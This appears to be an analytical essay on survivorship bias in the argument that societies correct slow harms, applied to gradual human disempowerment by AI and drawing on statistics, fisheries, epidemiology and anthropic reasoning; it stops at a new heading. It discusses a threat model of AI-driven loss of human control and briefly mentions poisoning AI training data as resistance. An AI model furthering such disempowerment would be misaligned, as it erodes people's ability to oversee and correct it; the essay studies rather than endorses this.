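# Survivorship bias in the argument that societies correct slow harms

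## The argument from corrected harms and the bias it is accused of

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed some selection, when the others are out of sight. Investors make this error when they judge fund managers by the funds that are still open. A common form of optimism about slow harms, which build up over years or decades with no single event to mark their start, may rest on the same error. Optimists point to slow harms that societies noticed and corrected, meaning that deliberate action reduced them lastingly, and expect the next one to go the same way. But people may remember those cases because the corrections worked. Harms that nobody corrected or even noticed make poor anecdotes and often leave no record.

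The dispute has become sharper because of one slow harm, gradual disempowerment, which is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps as AI replaces human participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, contrast this with the more familiar scenario in which an AI system seizes power abruptly. They argue that people keep large social systems in line with human interests partly through direct action, such as voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, for example, has reasons to keep them reasonably content. As AI takes over the labor and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. A loss in one area also makes losses in the others more likely, since economic power shapes politics and culture, which shape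 it in turn. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an effectively irreversible loss of control without any AI system planning it.

An obvious reply is that a slow harm leaves time to correct it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of avowedly rough notes on the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes this reply. It argues that by the time an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup becomes apparent, it may be too late to respond, whereas people can study a gradual loss of influence as it starts to play out and use powerful AI to help them respond. It adds that if the process threatened to disempower everyone, everyone would have a very large incentive to stop it. The practical conclusion is that work on the problem can wait.

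Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would notice the harm and stop it. They answer that pressure on one system spills over into the others, so people also lose the means of correcting the harm. A country might use its laws to protect human jobs, but the firms that gain from replacing workers would spend some of their gains on changing the laws and public opinion.

So far neither side needs any history. History comes in when someone asks whether people really do use the time that a slow harm gives them, and at that point the reply turns into an argument from past cases. It has three premises:

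1. Societies corrected the slow harms of the past.
2. The cases cited in support of this are representative of slow harms in general.
3. AI-driven disempowerment is a harm of the same kind.

Together, these claims imply that societies will probably correct AI-driven disempowerment as well. People who make the argument usually focus on the history and leave unstated the claim that the examples are representative, though the conclusion depends on it. Without it, the examples show only that societies corrected those particular harms. Survivorship bias is an objection to this unstated claim. Someone could accept every historical example and grant that AI resembles the older cases (a separate and difficult dispute), and still not know how often societies correct slow harms.

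### Three versions of the argument

Scott Adams, the creator of *Dilbert*, put forward the boldest version of the argument, which he called the law of slow-moving disasters. *Review of Scott Adams’ “How to Fail at Almost Everything and Still Win Big”*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, recounts a phone interview in which Adams said that "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed." He was talking about the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. He thought it very probable and expected it to turn out all right because of the law.

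His evidence was a list of examples, preserved in a passage that a reader later quoted in another forum discussion. Thomas Malthus predicted that population growth would outrun food, but farmers improved their methods. When Adams was a child, people generally assumed that a global nuclear war would destroy the world, but none has happened so far. The world was supposed to run out of oil, but drillers kept finding new ways to extract it. Government debt was supposed to wreck the American economy, but when Adams wrote, the deficit was shrinking and the stock market was surging.

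Adams counted all four entries on his list as successes, but readers in that discussion disputed most of them. One pointed out that the debt was still growing when Adams wrote, since a smaller deficit only slows its growth, so he had counted an unsolved problem as solved. Another doubted that the Soviet Union's peaceful collapse was a case of people foreseeing a disaster and avoiding it, since it surprised nearly everyone. A third objected that Malthus had described what would happen if population grew without limit, which it did not. Nobody there mentioned that the success in extracting more oil contributed to climate change, which Adams's list omits. That slow harm became clear only after the world had come to depend on fossil fuels.

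Commenters on the LessWrong review quickly listed tobacco, overfishing, pre-industrial deforestation, the African slave trade and perhaps antibiotic resistance as bad outcomes. They disagreed about tobacco. One held that the United States had dealt with smoking reasonably well within a few decades; another replied that worldwide deaths from smoking were still rising some sixty years after doctors had established the danger. They were disagreeing about what counts as fixed, and a correction rate means little without a rule for deciding that. But the exchange did show that bad outcomes were easy to find. Tobacco and overfishing are thoroughly documented, and they were missing from Adams's list because he had not looked for them.

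The law is also easy to defend against counterexamples, because it covers only disasters that people see coming "with plenty of advance notice". A defender can always say of a failure that the notice was too short or that too few people were looking. One well-documented failure refutes a strict reading of the law, but nothing could refute a loose reading, which therefore gives no guidance about a new case.

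The philosopher Stefan Schubert made a far more careful version of the argument in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). He proposed that forecasters too often assume society will sleepwalk into disaster, because they underestimate how hard people will work to avoid it. He called this error sleepwalk bias. His examples were Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, forecasts of environmental ruin and exhausted resources, and the Y2K bug. He offered two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. The other is that people slide between predicting and warning. "This will happen" and "this will happen unless we act" are worded almost alike, so a useful warning later looks like a forecast that was too gloomy.

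When a reader offered the First World War, the sinking of the *Titanic* and the 2008 financial crisis as cases of sleepwalking, Schubert answered that sleepwalking certainly occurs, but that people on average think it happens more often than it does. When another brought up Adams's law, he distanced himself from it. He presented his own claim as one consideration that stronger ones might outweigh. He later added conditions under which he would expect sleepwalking: the catastrophe comes too fast, is hard to observe, does not seem pressing enough to voters, involves conflict or free-riding, or turns out to be technically harder to deal with than people thought. He also noted that optimistic predictions like his can defeat themselves by discouraging action, just as gloomy ones can by prompting it.

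The newest version of the argument is an objection to how people build the scenarios. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a related scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which moderate AI harms accumulate until society breaks down. He finds that both include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback in the other direction, where people interpret what is happening to them, organize and push back. Both therefore show a society sliding toward catastrophe with no serious opposition. Jedlička thinks the record of earlier technologies makes this implausible. He cites the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm laborers attacked threshing machines. He sees early signs of similar resistance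 in the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, in hunger strikes and in attempts to poison the data that AI companies train on. He adds that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may help them organize.

Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. The Luddites therefore show that people resist, but they are poor evidence that resistance changes the outcome. He accepts this, and adds that a failed uprising may strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades. He defends the narrower claim that the road to disempowerment will have forks in it. He also warns that although societies have often escaped technological traps, "we should not succumb to survivorship bias", because nothing guarantees the same luck with machines that outthink people.

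### Survivorship bias, from shipwrecks to mutual funds

The best-known early statement of survivorship bias is in Cicero's dialogue *On the Nature of the Gods*, from 45 BC. Diagoras, a Greek nicknamed the Atheist, was visiting the island of Samothrace, where sailors who had survived storms hung up painted tablets to thank the gods for answering their vows. A friend pointed to the tablets and argued that so many rescues proved the gods cared about human affairs. Diagoras replied that there were no pictures of the people who had made their vows and drowned.

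Diagoras did not dispute the tablets. Every sailor on the wall may have prayed and survived. But his friend wanted to know how much good a vow does, and for that he also needed to count the drowned, in the right proportion to the survivors. He couldn't do that from the tablets, because the drowned had left no paintings.

Abraham Wald, a mathematician who worked for the American military during the Second World War as a member of Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, showed that missing cases can sometimes be reconstructed by calculation. In a series of memoranda from 1943, *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, he asked what bullet holes in returning aircraft reveal about how dangerous a hit is. In one worked example, 400 aircraft go out and 380 return. Of those 380, 320 have no hits, and the other 60 have 102 hits between them. Someone who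 inspected only the returning aircraft would conclude that planes survive every hit, since none of these 102 hits brought a plane down.

Wald also knew that 20 aircraft were missing. He assumed that enemy fire had brought down all of them and, in the simplest case, that every hit was equally dangerous. Under these assumptions, the chance of surviving a hit was about 85 percent. The popular version of the story, in which Wald advises officers to put the armor where the returning bombers have no holes, applies the same reasoning to separate parts of the aircraft. If returning planes seldom have holes in the engine, it is probably because most planes hit there don't return.

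Wald's method needed an assumption about how planes are lost and the number of planes that had taken off, which the air force had in its records. Nobody has an equivalent count for slow harms.

Financial economists have been able to find the missing cases instead of inferring them. Funds that perform badly tend to close or merge into better ones, and a database of the funds that exist today leaves them out, so the average past return of today's funds is higher than investors in general received. Edwin Elton, Martin Gruber and Christopher Blake (1996) measured the gap in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*. They followed every fund that existed at the end of 1976, including those that later vanished, and used the terms of each merger to work out what the merged fund's investors had received. Leaving out the vanished funds inflated average performance by a little under one percentage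 point a year. An overstatement of 0.8 of a point a year, compounded over twenty years, makes the final sum look about a sixth larger than it was.

The measurement was possible because the list of funds dated from before anyone knew which would fail. A list of slow harms compiled afterward starts with the ones that come to mind, so known outcomes can affect which harms it includes.

### How selection changes the share of corrections on a list

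Simple arithmetic shows how large the distortion can get. Let q be the true share of slow harms that societies corrected. Someone then compiles a list. Each corrected harm has some chance, a, of getting onto it, and each uncorrected harm has some chance, b. These are inclusion probabilities. Out of all slow harms, a fraction qa are both corrected and on the list, and a fraction (1 − q)b are uncorrected and on the list. The share of corrections among the harms on the list is therefore

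qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

Suppose that q is 0.30, a is 0.50 and b is 0.05. Out of 1,000 slow harms, societies correct 300, and half of those, 150, reach the list. Of the 700 uncorrected harms, one in twenty, or 35, reach it. Corrections therefore make up 150 of the list's 185 entries, or 81 percent. Even if every entry were accurate, a reader who took the list as representative would believe that societies correct about four in five slow harms, when the true figure is 30 percent.

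The odds on the list (corrected harms for each uncorrected one) equal the true odds multiplied by a/b. In the example, the true odds are 3 to 7 and corrected harms are ten times as likely to make the list, so the odds on the list are 30 to 7. The bias depends only on the ratio of a to b, so a list that includes one harm in a thousand is unbiased if it includes both kinds at the same rate, and a list with hundreds of entries can still be badly off. If uncorrected harms were more likely to be listed, the ratio would be below one and the list would make societies look worse than they are. This could happen, and the direction of the error cannot be determined from the formula alone.

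The next table gives the share of corrections on the list for several true shares and several degrees of selection.

| True share corrected (q) | a = b | a = 3b | a = 10b | b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 53% | 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 56% | 81% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 82% | 94% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

If about four in five harms on a list were corrected, the true share of harms corrected could be 60 percent with moderate selection or 30 percent with heavy selection. Calculating the true share from the list requires the ratio of a to b, which the list does not contain.

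The last column is the limiting case, where b is zero. The uncorrected term drops out and the expression becomes qa / qa, which is 1 for any q above zero. Anyone who sets out to collect examples of societies correcting slow harms sets b to zero by choosing that topic. The collection will be 100 percent corrections whether societies correct nine harms in ten or one in fifty. It shows that q is above zero, which refutes any claim that societies never correct slow harms, but it gives no information about how often they do.

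Adams's list is at or near that limit. Even if he did not choose his four cases to favor his law, the fact that all four were corrected is weak evidence for it. If the true share of harms that get corrected were 30 percent, four cases drawn at random would all be corrected less than one time in a hundred. At the same true share, if corrected harms were ten times as likely to occur to him as uncorrected ones, all four would be corrected about 43 times in a hundred. A longer list compiled the same way would not remove the bias. Its share of corrected harms would settle closer to 81 percent, and that precision would make the figure look more trustworthy.

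Selection damages Schubert's claim differently, because his claim compares what people predict with what then happens. If forecasters on average expect societies to correct 40 percent of slow harms and the true share is 30 percent, they are too optimistic. Someone who checks their forecasts against the list in the example will see 81 percent and wrongly conclude that they are much too pessimistic. This is likely to happen with well-known failed prophecies, such as Marx's or the Y2K panic, because a prophecy of doom becomes famous as a mistake only if the doom does not happen. A commenter under Schubert's post wrote that testing for sleepwalk bias would require a representative sample of predictions and warnings, along with their outcomes, which is hard to gather. He could think of averted disasters, and also of disasters that had happened despite warnings. Schubert's two causes do not depend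 on the examples and still give some reason to suspect the bias, but the examples cannot show how big it is or whether other errors outweigh it.

Jedlička's central objection holds up better than either. He says that the scenarios leave out a kind of feedback that exists, and a few genuine cases of resistance are enough to show that it exists, however he found them. He also claims that a smooth, unopposed slide into disempowerment is unlikely. That claim is about frequency, so it is open to the same question as the others. Historians can write about the Luddites because the Luddites broke machines and the state sent soldiers after them. Workers who lost a trade without a fight left much less evidence, and a count of past revolts cannot include them.

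## Harms that were never noticed or recorded

Nobody can deliberately correct a harm that nobody has noticed, so every unnoticed harm counts as uncorrected and cannot appear on anyone's list of examples. In the previous section's inclusion formula, such harms lower b without changing a. The size of the resulting bias depends on how many of them there are.

### Harms that nobody measured or reported

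Sometimes nobody measures the damage. People have breathed fine soot for as long as they have burned wood and coal, and it shortens lives, largely through heart and lung disease. American regulators already limited coarser dust when they first set limits on the finest particles in 1997, and they started building a nationwide network to monitor those particles around 1999. Before then, official statistics recorded many of the deaths as ordinary heart attacks and strokes, with nothing to connect them to air pollution.

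Other harms fall on victims who cannot describe them. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anesthesia, because many doctors believed that newborns could not feel pain as adults do and feared that the drugs were dangerous. In 1987 doctors at Oxford published a trial in which premature babies who received a strong painkiller during surgery had a smaller stress reaction and fewer complications than babies who received the usual light anesthesia. The usual anesthesia included a drug that paralyzed the babies, so they could not cry. Measurements of their stress hormones helped to change medical opinion.

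People who could report a harm may also gain by keeping quiet. The world's total catch of sea fish has been declining since the late 1980s, even though fishing effort grew, but for years the official totals did not show it because China over-reported its catches. Chinese officials often won promotion by raising output, so they had little reason to report that it was falling. In *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries*, the fisheries scientist Pauly (2016) credits a paper he and a colleague published in 2001 with exposing the decline.

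People can stay silent about a harm even when no one's career is at stake. *Missing the Slow Train* (Olson, 2016), an essay on why governments neglect gradual change, describes how societies reach unwritten agreements about what people may acknowledge in public, partly to avoid feeling afraid and helpless. Olson also cites an estimate by David Rejeski of the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, that changes slower than about 2 to 3 percent a year tend to stay off the political agenda. A harm that grows by 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years, so large harms could build up below that threshold.

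The threshold is a rule of thumb, though, and Olson's own examples count against taking it literally. He lists global warming, deforestation and the spread of drug-resistant infections, all of which scientists measure and newspapers report. People noticed these harms but neglected them, which is a different failure from not noticing. Someone compiling cases of slow harm can find them, but nobody could find the deaths from fine soot until someone compared death rates with air pollution.

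### Losses that became normal

A harm can also go unnoticed when the evidence for it is readily visible. In 1995 Pauly used the term "shifting baselines" for the way each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of its career as the natural state and measured losses from there. Since the stocks had already shrunk by then, no generation measured the whole decline. If a stock falls by 40 percent in each of three generations, every generation reports a loss of 40 percent, but the total loss is 78 percent.

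Pauly illustrates the habit with photographs of anglers beside their trophies in Key West, Florida, in 1956, the 1980s and 2007. The fish get much smaller over the years, but the anglers look just as pleased, and Pauly captions the 1980s picture "They are still happy and proud."

Shifting baselines also make corrections look more complete than they are. Suppose a law requires officials to rebuild a fish stock to its size of twenty years ago, when most of the fish were already gone. If they succeed, they can report a full recovery, and the case may be counted as a harm that society corrected.

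Biologists with old enough records can work out how many fish have gone, but lost skills and customs are harder to count because people disagree about whether they are losses. The blogger algon33 discussed them in *The Doomers Were Right*, an October 2025 essay responding to a familiar argument against worrying about new technology. According to that argument, people warned that television would ruin reading, that coffee shops would destroy the social order and that machines would put textile workers out of work, and the world thrived anyway. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has similarly compared fears about AI to fears about coffee.

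algon33 replies that the warnings largely came true. Machines did put textile workers out of work. Coffee shops did become breeding grounds for revolution. Once people had books, they stopped memorizing epic poems. When divorce became easier, more couples divorced. The essay grants that the warnings were often exaggerated, and that the benefits outweighed the losses. But it adds that this is a verdict by present-day values, and that the people who gave the warnings would probably think our lives much poorer in many ways. If algon33 is right, some of the famous false alarms are harms that happened, that nobody corrected and that people later stopped seeing as harms.

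Some of the examples seem to be changes in values rather than losses. A critic who feared that people would stop shaming single mothers was right about what would happen, but most people today are glad of it, and only someone who shares the critic's values would call it a harm. The textile workers, however, lost their livelihoods, which was a loss by their own standards and would be one by ours. The cheap cloth that later generations enjoyed did not help the workers.

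Memorization is a harder case. Hardly anyone today misses being able to recite an epic, but hardly anyone alive has ever been able to, so their contentment is weak evidence that nothing of value was lost. Young anglers, similarly, do not miss the large fish they never saw. Critics of writing who had never used a library were also badly placed to judge what people would gain from one. People who had lived both before and after the change would be the best witnesses, but for writing they died more than two thousand years ago.

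The essay's evidence is also weaker than its title suggests. It gives no figures on reading ability. The American divorce rate rose steeply in the 1960s and 1970s, but it has fallen since the early 1980s. A warning as vague as "coffee shops will destroy the social order" is easy to count as correct, because some revolutionaries were bound to meet in coffee shops. So the essay does not show how often warnings come true, but it does give a good reason to check each supposed false alarm before counting it as one, and to say whose values the count is based on.

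### Wrongs that nobody recognized at the time

Later generations sometimes judge past practices more harshly than people did at the time. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our own society is probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. By this he means a wrong that is serious (closer to death or slavery than to insult), large in scale, and the responsibility of many members of society. If he is right, a list of known harms may omit at least one enormous harm under way today, because most people do not think of it as a harm.

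His first argument generalizes from history. Almost every past society, he says, routinely oppressed people for their race, sex or religion, exploited foreigners or tortured prisoners, and many of the people responsible sincerely believed they were doing right. The Romans prided themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they still owned slaves and crucified people. They could not see how much moral progress remained, and he concludes that we probably have serious blind spots too.

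The ethicist John Danaher discussed some of the objections to the inference from past societies to ours in a blog post, *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe* (2019). A moral relativist would say that nobody can judge the past by present standards, and a moral conservative might say that the past had it right. Danaher thinks neither reply is believable about slavery or genocide. Williams assumes that there are moral facts for a society to get wrong, so his argument gives readers who deny this no reason to accept its conclusion.

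Another objection is that we may finally have got morality right, unlike past generations. Williams admits that some generation could be the first to do so, but thinks it naive to assume it is ours. He argues that a generation with no moral errors left would probably have been raised by people who had very few, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

Williams's evidence that past societies were wrong is that their conduct looks wrong to us. But any society with firm values would find that most others fell short of them, even if its own values were mistaken. The historical survey therefore supports the prediction that our descendants will condemn some of what we do. To conclude that we are actually in the wrong, one also has to believe that later moral views tend to be better than earlier ones. That is easy to believe about the abolition of slavery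 but harder to establish in general.

Williams says that he is not a historian and is giving his own impression. He challenges readers to name one society without such wrongs, but measuring how common they were would require a sample of societies. All his examples are wrongs that later generations recognized. They cannot include past wrongs that nobody has recognized yet, so the past may have been worse than he describes.

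Williams's second argument, which does not depend on history, is that a society could be badly wrong in many ways, such as about abortion, prisons, world poverty, or the treatment of animals. He notes that if pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as people, and the wrong of killing scales with consciousness, then Americans' slaughter of a hundred million pigs each year is a catastrophe. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure that each of 15 practices is acceptable, and that the 15 judgments are independent. The chance that all 15 are acceptable is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 percent, so at least one is more likely than not to be a catastrophe.

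The result depends on the starting figure. Someone who is 99 percent sure about each practice gets a 14 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. The chance also depends on how the errors are related. Williams points out that some errors exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently, which raises the chance. But if one sound moral outlook would protect a society from many of the errors at once, the chance falls. Confidence in each practice separately does not justify equal confidence in all of them together, but the argument does not settle how large the risk is.

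### Societies that left no record

Norse farmers lived in Greenland for more than four centuries. The last surviving written report of them is of a wedding at Hvalsey church in 1408, and historians have it because the couple later moved to Iceland. The settlement died out sometime in the fifteenth century. Archaeologists have proposed a colder climate and a collapsing trade in walrus ivory among the causes, but no settler's account survives of what went wrong or how people responded.

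Archaeologists can dig up abandoned farms, but nobody would be left to study a catastrophe that wiped out humanity. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this biases estimates of extreme risks such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. People can only observe a past that humanity survived, so the record will contain too few events of the kind that could have killed everyone. The paper calls the part of the past that no one could observe the anthropic shadow.

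The simplest model from Ćirković and colleagues has one possible catastrophe, which happens with probability P and which humanity survives with probability Q. Suppose P is one half, Q is one tenth, and there are 1,000 planets like Earth. The catastrophe strikes 500 of them and leaves survivors on 50, so with the 500 it missed, 550 planets are still inhabited. Only 50 of those 550, or one in eleven, have the catastrophe in their history, while its true probability of one half is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and the researchers conclude that we can learn nothing reliable from history about events that would certainly have killed everyone.

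Critics accept that survivors will on average see fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies, but they dispute that survivors who use the observed rate will therefore underestimate the risk. *Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) separated these two claims and questioned the second. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) gave the fullest account of why the second fails. Survivors also have the evidence that they survived, and over a long history survival is much more likely if catastrophes are rare.

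An example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose people look back over eleven equal periods and find one eruption, of a type that has a nine in ten chance of killing everyone. One hypothesis is that the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two, and another is that it is one in eleven.

- Among planets where people survive all eleven periods, finding exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is one in two. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe.
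- But surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is one in eleven.

The combined evidence favors one in eleven by about 72 to 1, the same ratio as for someone who flipped a coin eleven times, saw one head and never risked extinction, so the observed rate is a fair guide. It is contested whether people should also adjust their beliefs for the number of observers that each hypothesis implies. Thomas argues that they should not, because ordinary reasoning about coins would then depend on how many people the result of a toss affected.

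Thomas's argument is compatible with ordinary survivorship bias, which he illustrates with a researcher studying the Mediterranean diet. If the researcher seeks out ten hundred-year-olds who follow the diet, the absence of fatal heart attacks among them is no evidence that the diet is healthy. If the researcher had chosen the ten when they were young and all had reached a hundred, their survival would be good evidence. Earth's history resembles the second case, because nobody chose this planet for its luck, while a list of corrected harms resembles the first, because its compiler starts with harms whose outcomes are already known.

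### Estimating how many harms are missing

Capture-recapture, a method biologists developed to count wild animals, lets statisticians estimate how many cases nobody has recorded. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) mentions its use for people with HIV, casualties of armed conflict and victims of modern slavery. The method requires at least two lists that different people compiled independently, and the estimate comes from how much the lists overlap.

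Suppose one researcher lists 40 slow harms, another lists 30, and 12 harms are on both lists. The first researcher found 12 of the 30 harms on the second list, or 40 percent. If the second list is a fair sample, the first researcher probably found about 40 percent of all slow harms too. The first list has 40 harms, so the total is about 100. The two lists together contain 58 different harms, so about 42 are on neither.

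These numbers are so small that chance alone could shift the result a good deal. *Hepatitis A surveillance* counts cases of the disease with a formula corrected for small samples. Applied here, the formula gives a total of about 97 harms, with a 95 percent interval from about 65 to 129. The number of missing harms could therefore be anywhere from about 7 to 71.

The missing harms can change the correction rate a lot. Say that societies corrected 29 of the 58 listed harms, or half. If they corrected none of the 42 missing ones, the rate for all 100 is 29 percent. Some of the missing harms may have been local problems that a town fixed without attracting any historian, and if societies corrected all 42, the rate would be 71 percent. The estimate says how many harms are missing but not how they turned out. (Harms that someone prevented so early that they never became visible are a separate problem.)

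Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Two researchers who read the same newspapers and histories will tend to find the same harms and miss the same ones. If there are really 200 slow harms, but 100 of them never appeared in any source that either researcher would consult, both lists come from the other 100. Suppose the researchers again find 40 and 30 harms, with 12 in common. Their estimate is 100, which is right for the harms they could have found but only half the true total. The estimate is too low because using the same sources increases the overlap relative to the length of the lists.

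When epidemiologists estimate the total number of cases from the overlap between two lists, they regularly find that a case on one list is more likely to be on the other, which makes the estimate too low. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) explains that this happens when cancer cases are estimated from death certificates and hospital records, because severe cases are more likely to be in both. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway, describes another cause. When the police and the labor inspectors know of a death, the doctor who signs the death certificate has probably heard that it happened at work. The estimate can also be too high. If two researchers listed past harms separately and the second deliberately avoided those that everyone already knows, the overlap would be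 too small.

With only two lists of harms, a researcher cannot check whether the lists are independent. A third list allows a partial check, because the researcher can take the harms on it and see whether those on the first list are unusually likely to be on the second. No number of lists can help with a harm that is missing from every source, such as the deaths from soot before anyone compared cities. People who compile lists of slow harms mostly draw on the same published history, so the estimated total is best read as a minimum. Researchers also need a rule for deciding when two entries describe the same harm, which is simple for patients with names and birth dates but hard for "soil erosion" and "declining harvests".

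Some harms go unnoticed for years before someone discovers them, and the delay is on record. These cases help answer the objection that claims about unnoticed harms are untestable because every known example has been noticed. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone meant to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 doctors in Boston linked it to a vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. The cancer was almost unheard of in young women, so a handful of patients was enough to make the doctors look for a cause. The same number of extra cases of a common cancer would probably have gone unnoticed.

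The harm from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) took longer to notice. Manufacturers began selling them as refrigerants in the early 1930s. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a steep loss of ozone over Antarctica. A list of the world's slow harms made in 1970 would have left out both DES and CFCs, though both were already doing damage or about to.

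A researcher could estimate the share of harms that go unrecognized by taking a list of the harms recognized in some past year, such as 1970, and counting how many harms now known to have been under way then are missing from it. The share missing from the old list would be a rough guide to the share missing from a list made today. Better instruments and larger health databases may have shortened the delay in discovering harms since 1970, which would make the estimate too high. But the harms that take longest to discover are still undiscovered, so the delays on record are too short on average, which would tend to make the estimate too low. A harm that began in 1990 and takes forty years to discover will not be on any list until 2030.

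## Were the corrected harms the ones easiest to correct?

Some slow harms are much harder to correct than others, so even a complete list that includes every failure could mislead someone estimating the chances of correcting a new one. If societies mostly correct the easy ones, the overall correction rate will be too high an estimate for a hard harm and too low for an easy one.

Suppose there are 100 slow harms, all known to researchers. Forty are easy to correct, and societies correct 80 percent of those, or 32. The other 60 are hard, and societies correct 10 percent of those, or 6. The overall rate is 38 percent, but easy harms make up 32 of the 38 corrections and only 40 of the 100 harms. Applying the overall rate to a new harm that is known to be hard would overstate its 10 percent chance of correction almost fourfold.

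If it is unclear whether the new harm is hard to correct, the estimate falls in between. At even odds it is 45 percent, and if the harm is nine times as likely to be hard as easy, it is 17 percent. People who disagree about how hard AI-driven disempowerment would be to correct could therefore accept the same history and make very different forecasts.

Sorting harms by difficulty does not make up for the failures missing from a list. Suppose again that a corrected harm has a 50 percent chance of appearing on the list and an uncorrected one has a 5 percent chance. On average, the list will include 3 of the 6 hard harms that societies corrected and 2.7 of the 54 that they did not. A reader who looked only at the hard harms on the list would still conclude that societies correct about half of them.

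### Selecting on the outcome

Selecting on the outcome means choosing cases because they had a certain result, then looking for its causes in what the cases share. The political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly this can mislead. Several scholars had tried to explain why Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico grew so fast. All five governments had kept workers' organizations weak or under their control, so the scholars concluded that repressing labor helped economies grow. Some thought it attracted foreign investors, and others thought it kept labor cheap for export industries.

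Geddes pointed out that these scholars also needed evidence from slow-growing countries, which might repress labor just as much. She scored developing countries from 1, for free unions and regular strikes, to 4, for unions that were illegal or state-controlled, or for severe violence against workers. She then compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. She left out Communist countries, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those with long civil wars, either because the theory did not cover them or because their growth had other obvious causes.

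Among the East Asian countries, repression statistically accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth, and the more repressive countries grew faster. Across the developing world it accounted for 7 percent, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Among countries at least as advanced as South Korea it accounted for 1 percent. Scholars who studied East Asia had been misled because choosing that region had much the same effect as choosing fast-growing countries. Its economies averaged 5.2 percent growth a year, compared with 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa.

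Geddes argued that the five successes could not support the theory. She did not claim to have disproved it, since other factors can hide an effect when only two variables are compared.

Anyone who studies only corrected harms can make the same mistake. Most of these harms probably had determined campaigners, scientists who raised the alarm, and a law or treaty at the end, so these look like the causes of success. But climate change has had all three and remains uncorrected. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a 1996 article by the political scientists David Collier and James Mahoney, argues that even researchers who don't want to generalize beyond their chosen cases need to worry about this problem.

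Another of Geddes's examples was itself an argument that a society would correct a slow harm. The economist Albert Hirschman, who had studied inflation in Chile up to 1961, thought that the groups fighting over the country's income would eventually see that higher wages and prices gained them nothing, and that politicians would come to understand the problem better. His view seemed right because inflation had fallen from 33 percent in 1959 to 5 percent in 1960 and 10 percent in 1961. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that anyone had learned. She attributed the dip to the policies of a conservative president who had won with 31 percent of the vote. Hirschman's data ended during a temporary fall in inflation, and a list of corrected harms can make the same mistake by including harms that later return.

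Selection can also make a bad strategy look good. Managers learn from the companies they can see, which are the ones that survived, and books and the business press also concentrate on successful companies. Jerker Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) argues that this can give people false beliefs about what works, particularly about risky practices.

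Suppose 100 cautious firms each earn $5 million. Another 100 firms gamble, and half of them earn $15 million while the other half lose $5 million and close. Both groups average $5 million. But someone who looks only at the firms still in business will see gamblers earning three times as much as cautious firms and conclude that gambling pays.

Waiting for a late remedy is a gamble. If societies put off dealing with many harms, a history of the corrected ones will contain the cases in which a remedy arrived in time, and the delay will look sensible. Some advise that work on gradual disempowerment can wait, but showing how risky that advice is would require the cases in which people waited too long.

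### Conditions under which people fail to act

Checking whether difficulty determines which harms get corrected requires some account of what makes a harm difficult to correct. Schubert added five conditions to *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that can serve as one: speed, poor visibility, lack of urgency, conflict or free-riding (benefiting from others' efforts without contributing), and technical difficulty. He gave the 2008 financial crisis as a possible example of poor visibility, the First World War as an example of conflict, and climate change as an example of both lack of urgency and free-riding.

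Schubert noted that speed, visibility and urgency affect whether people recognize a problem in time, while conflict, free-riding and technical difficulty affect whether they can do anything about it. A slow harm escapes only the condition about speed, so the other four of his five conditions can still hold even with the ample warning that Adams's law treats as enough. Slowness may even make a harm harder to see or less urgent, since voters and officials tend to neglect gradual change.

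Schubert also suspected that people do not distinguish enough between disasters that society is likely to sleepwalk into and those it is not. In the example of 100 harms, this would mean giving every harm something like a 38 percent chance. Forecasters would then be much too pessimistic about easy harms, such as the Y2K bug, and much too optimistic about hard ones. Whether Schubert is right that excessive pessimism is the more common error depends on how many of the forecast harms are easy, which nobody has counted.

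His conditions are plausible, but he drew them up in response to readers' examples of famous disasters, and he and his readers already knew how those had ended. The conditions are hypotheses to test on other cases.

### The ozone and climate treaties

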